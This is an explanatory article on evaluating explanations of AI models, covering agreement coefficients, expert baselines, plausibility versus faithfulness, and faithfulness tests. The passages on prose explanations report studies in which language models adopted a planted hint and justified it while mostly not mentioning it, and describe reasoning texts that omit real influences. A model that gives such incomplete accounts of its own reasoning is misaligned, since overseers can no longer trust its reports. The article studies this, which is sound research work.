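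With alpha, the developer can also choose how to measure disagreement. For unordered categories, every mismatch counts the same. For numerical ratings, a common version squares the difference, so ratings of 4 and 5 count as a disagreement of 1, and ratings of 1 and 5 count as 16. Fleiss' kappa, which extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two raters, counts every mismatch the same. When three people scored a chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), Fleiss' kappa was lower than an alpha designed for ordered scores, because it counted neighbouring scores as full mismatches. A paper should therefore state which coefficient it used and, for alpha, which version.

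### When nearly all ratings are the same

When one answer dominates, correcting for chance can produce a low kappa even if raw agreement is high. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists assessed chest X-ray reports written by a model. When they graded how serious the errors in the abnormal findings were, they agreed 79 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.095. On another task, assessing the generated reports, they agreed 55 per cent of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.303.

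This is because most of the error grades were "no error". Working backwards from the two figures gives an expected chance agreement of about 77 per cent for the error grades, compared with about 35 per cent for the generated reports. The radiologists gave the same safety label throughout, so chance agreement was 100 per cent and kappa was undefined because its formula divides by zero.

A low kappa in such a sample means that the sample contained too few bad cases to show whether the raters would recognize the same ones, not that the raters were careless. To address this problem, *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) reports percent agreement, kappa and Gwet's AC1, a coefficient whose estimate of chance agreement is less sensitive to a dominant answer. It also gives a range for kappa, calculated by drawing 5,000 random samples from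 the rated reviews and recalculating kappa for each. The most useful thing a developer can publish is the table of counts behind the coefficients, from which readers can calculate whichever one they prefer.

### An audit of a speech-screening study

*From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) omits that table, and its result shows why the table matters. The system screens recordings of up to 30 seconds for signs of cognitive impairment. A language model then turns the feature scores and speech measurements into a short report, noting, for example, that vague words such as "something" suggest difficulty finding words. Two primary care physicians independently reviewed 70 of these reports, all on recordings the system had classified correctly. They agreed on 98 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.85.

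Haghbin and colleagues cite a "high agreement rate between physician assessments and LLM-generated reports". But Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and the raters here were the physicians, so it measures how much they agreed with each other rather than with the reports. The paper does not state what question the physicians answered, what scale they used or how many reports they approved.

The table shows what the two published figures could mean if each physician answered yes or no to whether a report was right. Only those two figures come from the study; the counts are hypothetical.

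| Both approve | Both reject | Split | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 3 | 1 | 98.6 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 66 | 1 | 98.6 | 0.85 |
| 65 | 3 | 2 | 97.1 | 0.73 |
| 69 | 0 | 1 | 98.6 | 0.00 |
| 35 | 34 | 1 | 98.6 | 0.97 |

Counts of 66 joint approvals, 3 joint rejections and 1 split reproduce both the percent agreement and the kappa, provided that the paper cut 98.6 to 98 instead of rounding it up. Both figures would be the same if the physicians had jointly rejected 66 reports and approved 3. Mass rejection is very unlikely, because the paper describes the reports as matching the patients well, but the agreement figures cannot rule it out. Each physician's approval rate would have shown whether the physicians approved most of the reports or rejected most of them.

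The kappa also depends heavily on a few reports. If the physicians had split on one more report, it would have dropped from 0.85 to about 0.73. Under this reconstruction, both physicians rejected only three reports. If they had both accepted those three, kappa would have been zero, although percent agreement would not have changed. If a developer repeatedly drew samples of 70 from these cases, about one sample in 20 would contain no joint rejection, leaving kappa at zero or undefined. A larger sample with more poor reports, including reports on wrong predictions, would have given a steadier estimate.

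### Low agreement in a control-engineering study

*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) had the opposite difficulty, because its raters hardly agreed. The paper's method explains the actions of controllers that plan ahead, such as one that heats a greenhouse before the temperature drops too far. Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated the explanations on five-point scales.

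| Quality | Mean rating | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.43 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 3.29 | 0.12 |
| Trust | 3.21 | 0.14 |

The paper calls the agreement on clarity "moderate" and the agreement on accuracy and trust low. In the textbook *Content Analysis*, Krippendorff gives 0.800 as the customary minimum for alpha, and 0.667 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. All three results are far below both thresholds. Even under the more lenient labels that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, which many researchers borrow, "moderate" starts at 0.41 and 0.26 is only "fair".

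These thresholds are conventions that Krippendorff set for research that treats ratings as data about the things rated. They suit the accuracy question because an explanation of why the heating came on is either technically correct or not. If experts disagree about that, their average rating is weak evidence of correctness. Two of the seven raters were psychologists, who may not have been able to judge technical correctness. Trust is more personal, so experts could reasonably differ about it, and a developer might want to know the range of views more than the average.

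Naagarajan and colleagues defend the low figures by pointing out that theorists and practitioners value different things in an explanation, and that other studies of explanations have found similarly low agreement. They also argue that the raters agreed more about which method was best. When the experts compared explanations in pairs, they preferred the new method to LIME and to SHAP, another standard feature-attribution method, in 62 to 71 per cent of comparisons.

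Comparing pairs is a sensible way to remove one source of disagreement, because it no longer matters that one expert gives mostly 4s and another mostly 2s. But experts can prefer the same method overall without agreeing on individual cases. If two experts each chose the new method at random 68 per cent of the time, they would agree in 56 per cent of comparisons by chance. The paper reports no chance-corrected agreement for the comparisons, so they support the claim that the panel preferred the method overall, but not that its members preferred it in the same cases.

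Alpha can also be low because all the explanations are of similar quality and nearly every rating is a 3 or a 4. The disagreement expected by chance is then small, so ordinary differences of one point are enough to push alpha towards zero, even though the experts' opinions are close. The developer can chart how often each expert gave each rating to distinguish this case from one in which some experts gave 1 and others gave 5 to the same explanation.

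### Experts as a ceiling

Judging whether an overlap score is high requires two reference points. The ceiling is the agreement between experts, because an explanation can hardly be expected to match one expert much better than another expert does. The floor is the score of a trivial explanation made without looking at the case.

For text, the ceiling varies considerably between tasks. In DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, the F1 between people's rationales was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages and 0.87 for checking factual claims. An explanation with an F1 of 0.73 would therefore look excellent on the first task but mediocre on the second. Comparison with a majority vote inflates the Wikipedia figure, and the fact-checking figure comes from only 24 documents.

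Saporta and colleagues set an influential early ceiling for medical heatmaps by measuring how well radiologists agreed with each other. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others drew outlines and chose a representative point for comparison. Grad-CAM, an earlier version of Grad-CAM++, generally did best of the seven heatmap methods tested, but its hit rate was on average 29.4 per cent worse than the comparison radiologists'. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 65.9 per cent, and was generally larger for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

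In newer work, heatmaps still score below radiologists. Using the same radiologist benchmark, Wienholt and colleagues report average hit rates of 0.814 for radiologists, 0.376 for Grad-CAM and 0.485 for the best version of their own method, while Chapagai and colleagues report 0.888 for radiologists and 0.575 for Grad-CAM. The heatmaps in these studies explain different classifiers, and the averages cover different sets of findings, so the difference between the two Grad-CAM figures does not measure progress.

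An explanation can score above the ceiling if it happens to be closer to the reference than an individual expert is, particularly where experts disagree. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Wienholt and colleagues' method reached a hit rate of 0.540, compared with only 0.510 for the comparison radiologists.

A score far below the ceiling also has several possible causes. Saporta and colleagues caution that poor overlap may come from the model or from the heatmap method, and that it is difficult to know which. The measure itself can also lower the score. Wienholt and colleagues note that radiologists mark an enlarged heart by outlining or pointing to the whole heart, while heatmaps often highlight only the edges that were most useful to the classifier. Both are reasonable, but the difference lowers the heatmap's agreement score.

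An experiment by Bang and colleagues illustrates how large this effect can be. They trained a model to recognize handwritten digits in images that also contained a coloured square. The colour was random, so the model had to use the digit, and it was right 98 per cent of the time. Yet its heatmaps had an average IoU of 0.29 with the digit and a hit rate of 0.70. A developer who expected scores near 1 would have wrongly concluded that the model was relying on something other than the digit.

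### Trivial explanations as a floor

A floor shows how much of a score comes from the task alone. For the 40-word note, the obvious floor is the score for five words picked at random. On average, 0.75 of those five words would be ones the doctor marked, giving an expected F1 of 0.14. Explanation B's score of 0.18 is barely higher. If the ceiling were an F1 of 0.80 between a second doctor's marks and the first doctor's, explanation A would cover 89 per cent of the distance from the floor to the ceiling, and B would cover 7 per cent.

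Random selection is often too weak a baseline, because experts' marks tend to fall in predictable places. In photographs, for example, the object is usually near the middle, so *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* (2018) included a baseline in its pointing game that always chose the centre of the image.

Medical images are even more predictable. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, averaged all the expert outlines from their training and validation images into a single map and used it as the "explanation" for every test image. For collapsed lungs, this map had an AUPRC of 0.142, while eight heatmap methods ranged from 0.024 to 0.224. For pneumonia, it scored 0.465, and the methods ranged from 0.160 to 0.519. Only one of the eight methods scored significantly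 higher than the fixed map on either task. Without this baseline, a developer could easily have presented an AUPRC of 0.45 for pneumonia as a success, even though the fixed map scored higher.

Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) found in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* that the ceiling and the floor can coincide. They used eye-tracking records of five radiologists who each read the same 91 chest X-rays. To set the ceiling, they correlated a map of where one radiologist looked with the average map of the other four. For the floor, they used a plain outline of the lung area. They scored Grad-CAM heatmaps in the same way, using a standard model and one with attention gates, which are components that learn to give some parts of an image more weight.

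| Map | Correlation with radiologists' gaze | Corrected for the common gaze pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.632 | 0.028 |
| Plain outline of the lungs | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, standard model | 0.437 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, model with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 |

The outline matched the radiologists' gaze as well as another radiologist's gaze did, although it contained no information about disease. Radiologists look mostly at the lungs and heart in every X-ray, so any map that covers this area scores well whatever the image shows. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the gaze maps from all the X-rays and subtracting each map's correlation with that average. The outline then scored well below the radiologists, and the ranking of the two heatmaps reversed.

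After correction for the common gaze pattern, the heatmap from the model with attention gates scored 0.029, almost the same as another radiologist's 0.028. Both scores are close to zero because radiologists' gaze differs only slightly from one X-ray to the next, so the match covers a small part of their gaze. On another corrected measure, where a random map scores 0.5, the heatmap scored 0.529, below the radiologists' 0.558. Gaze is also only a rough record of an expert's reasons, since radiologists have to look at healthy areas to rule out disease there.

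## Why agreement with experts does not show faithfulness

An explanation can score well against experts' marks without having anything to do with the model. Arun and colleagues averaged expert outlines into a fixed map that scored well, although it would have been the same for any classifier. A faithful explanation has to change when the model's reasons change, so a score that such a map can reach is no evidence of faithfulness. A much higher score would be harder to dismiss, but it still would not settle whether the explanation is faithful, because experts are not judging what the model relied on.

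### What experts can judge

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness. Judging faithfulness requires knowing how the model reached its output. A radiologist looking at a heatmap does not know this about the classifier, and would not need the heatmap if they did. The radiologist does know where the signs of pneumonia are, but comparing the heatmap with those signs measures only its plausibility.

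Stored annotations have the same problem, because an expert's marks record what the model should have used. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations should be as accurate for wrong predictions as for right ones. Suppose a classifier predicts pneumonia in a healthy lung because a fold of skin has cast a shadow on the X-ray. An accurate heatmap would highlight the shadow, but it would score badly against the annotations because no radiologist would mark the shadow as evidence of pneumonia.

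Even experts also tend to trust too readily that an explanation is faithful, according to a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues that Jacovi and Goldberg cite.

People often understand part of a model, so it is too strong to claim that anyone who understood the model would not need an explanation. A developer who has removed a printed marker from a set of X-rays and seen the accuracy collapse knows that the classifier relies on the marker, and can tell that a heatmap showing only the lungs is incomplete. But the developer learned this by experimenting on the classifier, and a radiologist would not learn it from 20 years of reading X-rays. Expertise in the subject therefore does not qualify someone to judge faithfulness, though people who have tested the model can sometimes judge it.

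### One score for two unknowns

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that an agreement score depends on both what the model has learned and how well the explanation method reports it, and that the score does not separate the two. The paper compares an explanation method to a telescope, which reveals distant objects but does not form them. If astronomers chose telescopes by how closely the view matched their existing star charts, they would reject a good telescope that showed an unknown star.

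The table shows the possible combinations for a chest X-ray classifier that relies either on the diseased part of the lung or on a marker printed in the corner.

| What the classifier used | What the heatmap highlights | Is the heatmap faithful? | Agreement with radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased area | Diseased area | Yes | High |
| Diseased area | Printed marker | No | Low |
| Printed marker | Printed marker | Yes | Low |
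| Printed marker | Diseased area | No | High |

Experts may agree with a heatmap because it accurately shows what a sound classifier relies on, or because it fails to show that the classifier relies on a shortcut. They may disagree because the heatmap is wrong, or because it correctly shows a shortcut. Some developers still choose explanation methods by how plausible the output is, including 32 per cent of the 25 machine-learning practitioners in a user study the paper cites.

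A rise in agreement can mean different things depending on what the developer changed. If the developer retrained the model and kept the explanation method, the model may have learned to use better evidence. If the developer kept the model and switched methods, the model's reasons haven't changed. The new explanations look more like the experts' marks, but they are more faithful only if the model was already using the experts' evidence. Otherwise, choosing the method with the higher agreement score leads to more misleading explanations. The higher agreement may also disappear on another model or task.

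The paper goes further and argues that, for a given explanation, plausibility and faithfulness are statistically independent. This holds only if nothing connects the experts' reasons with the model's. A model trained on experts' labels may have learned some of their reasons, in which case an explanation that matches the experts' reasons is somewhat more likely to match the model's too. How much more likely depends on how often the model reasons like an expert, which is usually what the developer wants to find out.

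Some developers try to avoid the problem by building the explanation into the model. One component, the selector, picks words from the text, and another, the predictor, produces the output from those words alone. Researchers have generally accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives no other input. However, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how the real reason for the output can still be hidden in such a model.

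Their example is a review whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is short. Suppose that "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed" is. A selector that has learned to imitate human rationales will rarely pick "Iran", because people avoid giving it as a reason. It can instead pass "disappointed" to the predictor whenever "Iran" has already determined that the label should be negative. The predictor then outputs "negative" and the highlighted word looks reasonable, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the output positive. In this case, training the selector to agree with people hides the model's reliance on "Iran".

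The film review is hypothetical, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested real models with selectors. They trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For one model, the classifier predicted the decisions on film reviews correctly 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that a selection can carry information that a reader would not think to look for, though it does not prove that the predictor used the positions.

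### Training a model to agree with people

If agreement with people showed that a model used the right evidence, training the model to produce explanations that agree with people should also improve its behaviour. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested this on images planted with both the right evidence and a shortcut.

Each image showed a shoe, coat or other fashion item pasted onto an unrelated photograph, and the model had to identify the item from ten classes. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. In training, it matched the item in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of images. In the main test, it matched only at chance level, so a model that relied on it would do badly. The researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet18, and a newer type, a vision transformer. The results below are for ResNet18;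 the transformer results supported the same general conclusions.

The outline of the item served as the human rationale. Dembinsky and colleagues used it in four ways, each adding an objective to ordinary training.

| Objective | How it uses the outline | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Penalizes attribution outside the item | More plausible explanations, little change in behaviour |
| Alignment | Rewards an attribution map that matches the outline | More plausible explanations, little change in behaviour |
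| Sufficiency | Adds training images that show only the item on a plain background | Largest gains in accuracy, modest gains in plausibility |
| Uncertainty | Trains the model to be unsure when the item is hidden | No consistent gain in either |

The objectives that acted on the explanation raised the average share of attribution inside the item by up to 14 percentage points, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on images of the item alone raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The researchers chose the strength of each objective by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts, so these figures were not biased towards good-looking explanations.

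The researchers also tested each model on images that contained only the item or only the shortcut. Sufficiency most reliably shifted the model towards the item, particularly when the shortcut was a square or a closely matched background. It worked less well against the tint, which also covers the item and so remains when the background is cut out. Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

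A comparison of six explanation methods also suggested that the explanations had changed more than the models. Invariance and Alignment had adjusted a simple gradient map, which shows how strongly the output reacts to tiny changes in each pixel. The gains in plausibility carried over well to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which also use gradients, but were weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and Occlusion, which work by altering the image. If the models had switched to using the item, all six methods should have shown it.

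Dembinsky and colleagues also measured fidelity, their term for faithfulness, by altering pixels in order of their scores and checking when the prediction changed. Training on images of the item alone often lowered fidelity. When the background matched the item in 95 per cent of training images, training on images of the item alone improved accuracy and made the model rely more on the item, but fidelity fell for all six methods.

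A model trained with all four objectives together, on images with a closely matched square, was even harder to interpret. Its accuracy rose, it relied more on the item and less on the square, and its explanations moved towards the item. Fidelity fell across the explanation methods, even though a developer would probably have called the training a success. The researchers suggest that training shifted the explanations towards the item more than it shifted the model's reliance, so the explanations no longer showed how much the model still relied on the square. Explanations of the original model could be highly faithful because they highlighted the square.

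The paper interprets its results through Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Agreement with human rationales was supposed to indicate that a model used the right evidence, but training a model directly for agreement could raise its score without much changing the evidence it used.

The fidelity results are less certain than the accuracy results. The fidelity test measures how a model reacts to one way of altering an image, and training on isolated items had already exposed the model to blank backgrounds, so the test itself could account for some of the fall. This is less likely because adding noise instead of blanking pixels gave similar results. The images were also artificial, and natural shortcuts are rarely so easy to outline. Dembinsky and colleagues do not reject training with rationales in general, and they cite work on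 detecting cracks in materials where rationales derived from physics were useful.

### Convincing prose

Prose explanations widen the gap between plausibility and faithfulness because language models learn from large amounts of text in which people justify their decisions. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) warned that making models' explanations of their own outputs more convincing could make those explanations less faithful.

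In one of their examples, a model judges whether it is plausible that the footballer David Silva took a throw-in. With "plausible" listed as option B, the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. After the researchers swapped the options, the model again chose B, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. A football expert could reject the second explanation, but one who saw only the first would probably approve it, even though the order of the options seems to have influenced the model's answer more than facts about football did.

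Newer experiments introduce a known influence on a model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a suggested answer to the question. Models usually gave that answer and justified it, even where they would often have answered differently without the hint. Of two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Better models may mention such influences more often, but a reader cannot tell from a fluent justification whether it omits one.

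What the account mentions can also depend on which text the developer shows people. Many recent models write a long reasoning text before the answer that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in open-weight models, whose internal numbers are public, 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged a hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the answers. These figures come from a keyword search, which cannot distinguish a text that relies on a hint from one that mentions it and rejects it. Even so, experts who rate only the visible answer will often rate an account that omits the hint.

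*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) shows that explanations can agree more closely with people while becoming either more or less faithful. In the study, language models explained each decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. An edit counted as faithful if the model's decision did change. Larger models made edits that were more faithful and matched human rationales more closely. A prompt that used rationales to guide the edits also brought them closer to human rationales, but made them less faithful. Agreement scores alone would not have shown a developer whether faithfulness had risen or fallen.

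Models are usually more accurate when they write reasoning text, but this does not show that the text records how they reached the answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an analogy. A person has to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person needs the words on the board to solve the problem, but may do several calculations before writing down one result, and may use abbreviations that mean something else to an outside observer. The board then leaves out much of the work, and an observer who takes the words at face value may misunderstand the rest.

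In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people follow AI reasoning texts. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solve 15 easy maths problems, then deleted earlier sentences from the reasoning one at a time and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on it. They then gave 80 graduates 50 multiple-choice questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one.

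The participants were right 29 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and none of them reached 50 per cent. Neither a background in science or technology nor thinking longer about a question made a significant difference. Accuracy was 38 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 per cent, below chance, for Qwen-3.

One question shows why the task was so hard. Participants had to choose the earlier sentence whose deletion affected the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might well choose the sentence that repeated the problem, including the 60 metres, but deleting it made no difference because the length was still in the problem itself. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Participants may have looked for the source of the information, although the instructions explained that the experiment measured the effect of a deletion,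 and participants even saw how the later sentence would change. The problems were simple, so the result may not carry over to other subjects.

Answers that more participants agreed on were no more likely to be correct. The most popular answer was correct on 40 per cent of all questions. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, it was also correct 40 per cent of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42). High inter-rater agreement among people who read an explanation may therefore mean only that they share a misunderstanding.

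Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a decision, writing a plausible rationale for it and explaining it. Plausibility ratings support only the claim that a model can write plausible rationales. To support the claim that it can explain decisions, the evidence has to show that weaker systems would not have done equally well. The paper is about language models used to explain why people made certain choices, but its reasoning also applies to accounts of a model's own output.

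A developer can apply this standard by giving a second language model the case and the output, but no access to the original model, and asking it to write reasons for the output. If experts rate those reasons as highly as the original explanation, their ratings cannot show that the original reflects the model. This comparison adds little work to the rating study. If experts prefer the original explanation, that may only be because it is better written.

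### What agreement can still be used for

Agreement can still be useful for checking the model instead of the explanation, which is how Bang and colleagues use it. In the coloured-square experiment described earlier, they also trained a digit classifier on images in which the colour matched the digit. Its accuracy was 99.6 per cent on similar images, so ordinary testing would not have revealed a problem. But the highest-scoring pixel in its heatmap was on the digit in only 4.8 per cent of images, compared with 69.9 per cent for the classifier that had to use the digit.

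They also found a shortcut already present in a set of face photographs, where people with black hair were more likely to be smiling than people with blond hair. They trained a classifier on an exaggerated version of this pattern. It was 93.6 per cent accurate on similar photographs but only 66.2 per cent on a balanced set. Its heatmaps never had their highest-scoring pixel on the mouth. A developer who knows that a smile should involve the mouth can investigate why this score is so low, without having suspected hair colour in advance.

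This use of agreement requires a faithful heatmap. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that heatmap methods can mislead, but argue that combining many decisions compensates for occasional errors. Combining decisions helps with random errors, but not with a method that highlights the wrong thing in every image. The scores also depend strongly on the heatmap method. Across a large set of image classifiers, IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with a simple gradient method and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. In the experiments with planted shortcuts, the researchers confirmed what the models relied on by measuring accuracy after removing the shortcut, not by measuring agreement.

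Even when a heatmap is faithful, low agreement is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault. Three smile classifiers with accuracies of 92 or 93 per cent used different parts of the face. The highest-scoring pixel was on the mouth in 84 per cent of images for one classifier, but in fewer than 1 per cent for another, which relied more on the nose. A smile changes much of the face, so the nose may also be a valid cue. High agreement does not prove sound reasoning either. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model that recognizes apples only by their red colour. Its heatmap would highlight the apple, but the model would fail on a green one.

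There is also evidence in favour of prose explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that when a model explained its decisions, other models could better predict what it would do in similar cases. Their accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. Such explanations therefore contain real information about the model, although some were still badly misleading. In a dilemma about pedestrians, one model's choice contradicted its own explanation after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

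These results support the faithfulness of some prose explanations, but they do not support expert agreement as a way to measure it, because the evidence came from comparing predictions with behaviour. However, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit models' accounts of themselves, partly because small changes in the prompt can alter the output. If that is right, developers need better tests, and expert ratings cannot substitute for them.

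Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, defend readers' ratings more directly. They removed any statement of the answer from one model's reasoning text, gave the text to other models, and checked whether the models then gave the same answer. On medical calculations, agreement among the models rose from 25 per cent without any reasoning text to as much as 66 per cent when they shared one. Fifteen researchers in computing or healthcare also rated reasoning texts for clarity, ease of following and how confident they were that they had understood. Texts that led more models to the same answer tended to receive higher ratings.

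This suggests that readers can recognize a text that leads others to its conclusion, a useful quality when teaching or handing work to a colleague. The evidence is thin, because the ratings covered only four ways of producing the text. Pal and colleagues treat this quality as separate from faithfulness. A text can lead several models to the same wrong answer, and the ratings tracked the models' agreement more closely than their accuracy. In a separate experiment, further training of one small model raised agreement among the models that read its texts from 11 to 39 per cent, while the accuracy of their answers stayed at about 30 per cent. A developer could reasonably use such ratings to choose the clearer of two explanations if other tests had already shown both to be faithful.

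## Testing faithfulness without expert judgment

Most faithfulness tests change the input or the model's learned numbers, then check whether the output or the explanation changes as it should.

### Erasing or keeping the cited words

The simplest test erases the words that an explanation highlights and runs the model again. DeYoung and colleagues call the resulting fall in probability comprehensiveness:

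comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

Here *m*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives its original answer when it receives the full input *x*, and *r* is the set of highlighted words. A high value is a pass because it means the model relied on at least some of those words, while a value near zero is a fail. A negative value means the model became more confident in its original answer after the highlighted words were removed.

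The reverse test keeps only the highlighted words:

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

An explanation passes if its sufficiency score is low, which means the highlighted words alone gave nearly the same probability as the full text. The name is easy to misread, because a more sufficient explanation gets a lower score.

In the 40-word note from earlier, explanation A overlapped far better with the doctor's marks than explanation B did. Suppose that the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.90, and that the two tests produce these invented results:

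| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the full note | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability after erasing the highlighted words | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Probability with only the highlighted words | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The doctor would prefer the less faithful explanation. Both explanations highlight "cough", but the model's output barely changed when the developer erased A's selection, which includes that word. The effect of erasing B's selection therefore comes mainly from its four words about the ward and the bed. The model has probably learned that patients on that ward tend to have pneumonia, a shortcut that a comparison with the doctor's marks would not have revealed.

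A faithful explanation can also score low on comprehensiveness when the note contains redundant evidence. If a note mentions both "fever" and "temperature of 39", the model may use both, yet its prediction may barely change when either one is removed. The sufficiency test helps to detect this redundancy. If A's words alone had given 0.88, the developer would have known that the model could recognize pneumonia from either the symptoms or the ward.

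Feature scores rank every word instead of selecting a few, so DeYoung and colleagues erase the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the results. They also test random rankings, because erasing half a text may lower the probability whichever words are erased. For film reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.058 for a random ranking, 0.187 for LIME and 0.129 for attention weights, which are numbers that a model uses to combine information from different words.

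Attention weights nevertheless agreed with people's rationales better than LIME did in five of the benchmark's seven datasets, including film reviews. LIME scored better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all seven, so a developer choosing between the two by agreement would usually have picked the one that scored worse on faithfulness. LIME has an advantage on these tests, though, because it works by altering the text, much as the tests do.

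### Inputs the model has never seen

A note with five words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.35 could come partly from the damage to the text rather than from the loss of those particular words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires, for a test to be valid, that the model's training included the altered inputs or explicitly prepared the model for them. A classifier trained only on complete notes does not meet this requirement.

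Developers can reduce the problem without retraining the model. They can erase many random sets of five other words, each of which does similar damage to the text. If the probability stays near 0.88, damage alone is unlikely to explain a fall to 0.35. They can also replace the words with neutral filler and check whether the explanations still rank in the same order.

Training the model on texts with random gaps is a more thorough remedy, but it produces a different model, and the results apply only to that one. Another approach is to erase the highlighted features throughout the training data and train a new model on what remains. The new model may learn to use other features, so this test measures how much useful information the erased features held, not whether the original model used them.

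### Randomizing the model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Replacing them with random numbers removes what the model learned, so a faithful explanation of its output should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this idea into a test. For example, if a model multiplies one measurement by 3 and another by 1, then adds the results, its gradient explanation is the pair (3, 1), so changing the weights changes the explanation.

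The developer produces a heatmap for the trained model, then randomizes the weights all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or one layer at a time while the others stay fixed. After each randomization, they produce a new heatmap and calculate its correlation with the original. If the two maps remain similar, the method fails, because most of what it shows does not depend on what the model has learned. The fixed map that Arun and colleagues made by averaging expert outlines would fail because it does not change with the weights.

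Failing the test can rule out a bad method, but passing it does not establish that a method is accurate. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass, because new weights would produce new noise.

This test has ruled out some convincing methods. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* reports that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two ways of producing detailed heatmaps, depended on neither the model's weights nor its training data, although they did well on other measures. This can happen because, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains, a map that only traces the edges in a picture looks coherent even though it has nothing to do with the decision. When that paper ran the test on its own image classifier, the maps changed substantially.

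The outcome also depends on the set-up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) cautions that how the tester draws the random weights matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the data and the task matter too. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to recognize the digit and another to recognize the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random model. When a picture contains only one object, maps for a trained model and a random one may both highlight it, which could explain some of the earlier failures. Developers should therefore run the test on their own model and data instead of relying on a published list of methods that passed.

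### Planting a known shortcut

Another advantage of the images with two objects was that the researchers knew what a correct explanation would highlight. A developer can get the same advantage by planting a shortcut in the training data, for example by adding a meaningless code, "K7", to 95 per cent of the pneumonia notes and to very few of the others. A model trained on these notes will probably learn to rely on the code. The developer then checks whether the explanations highlight it.

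Before that, the developer has to confirm that the model uses the code. Dembinsky and colleagues did this for their planted cues by measuring how far accuracy fell when they randomized the cues. If the model ignores the code, an explanation that leaves it out is correct. Once the developer has confirmed that the code drives the output, an explanation passes if it highlights the code and fails if it highlights "fever" and "crackles" instead.

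The test has two main limitations. It examines the explanation method on a model built for the test, so the result may not carry over to the model in use. Planted cues also tend to be easy to display. A heatmap can show a marker in one corner, but it has no obvious way to show that a model relied on a slight tint across the whole image.

For language models, the planted cue is usually a suggested answer, as in the hint experiments described earlier. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that such hints sway newer models less often. If a hint doesn't affect a model's answer, there is no influence for the explanation to disclose, so the test becomes less informative as models improve.

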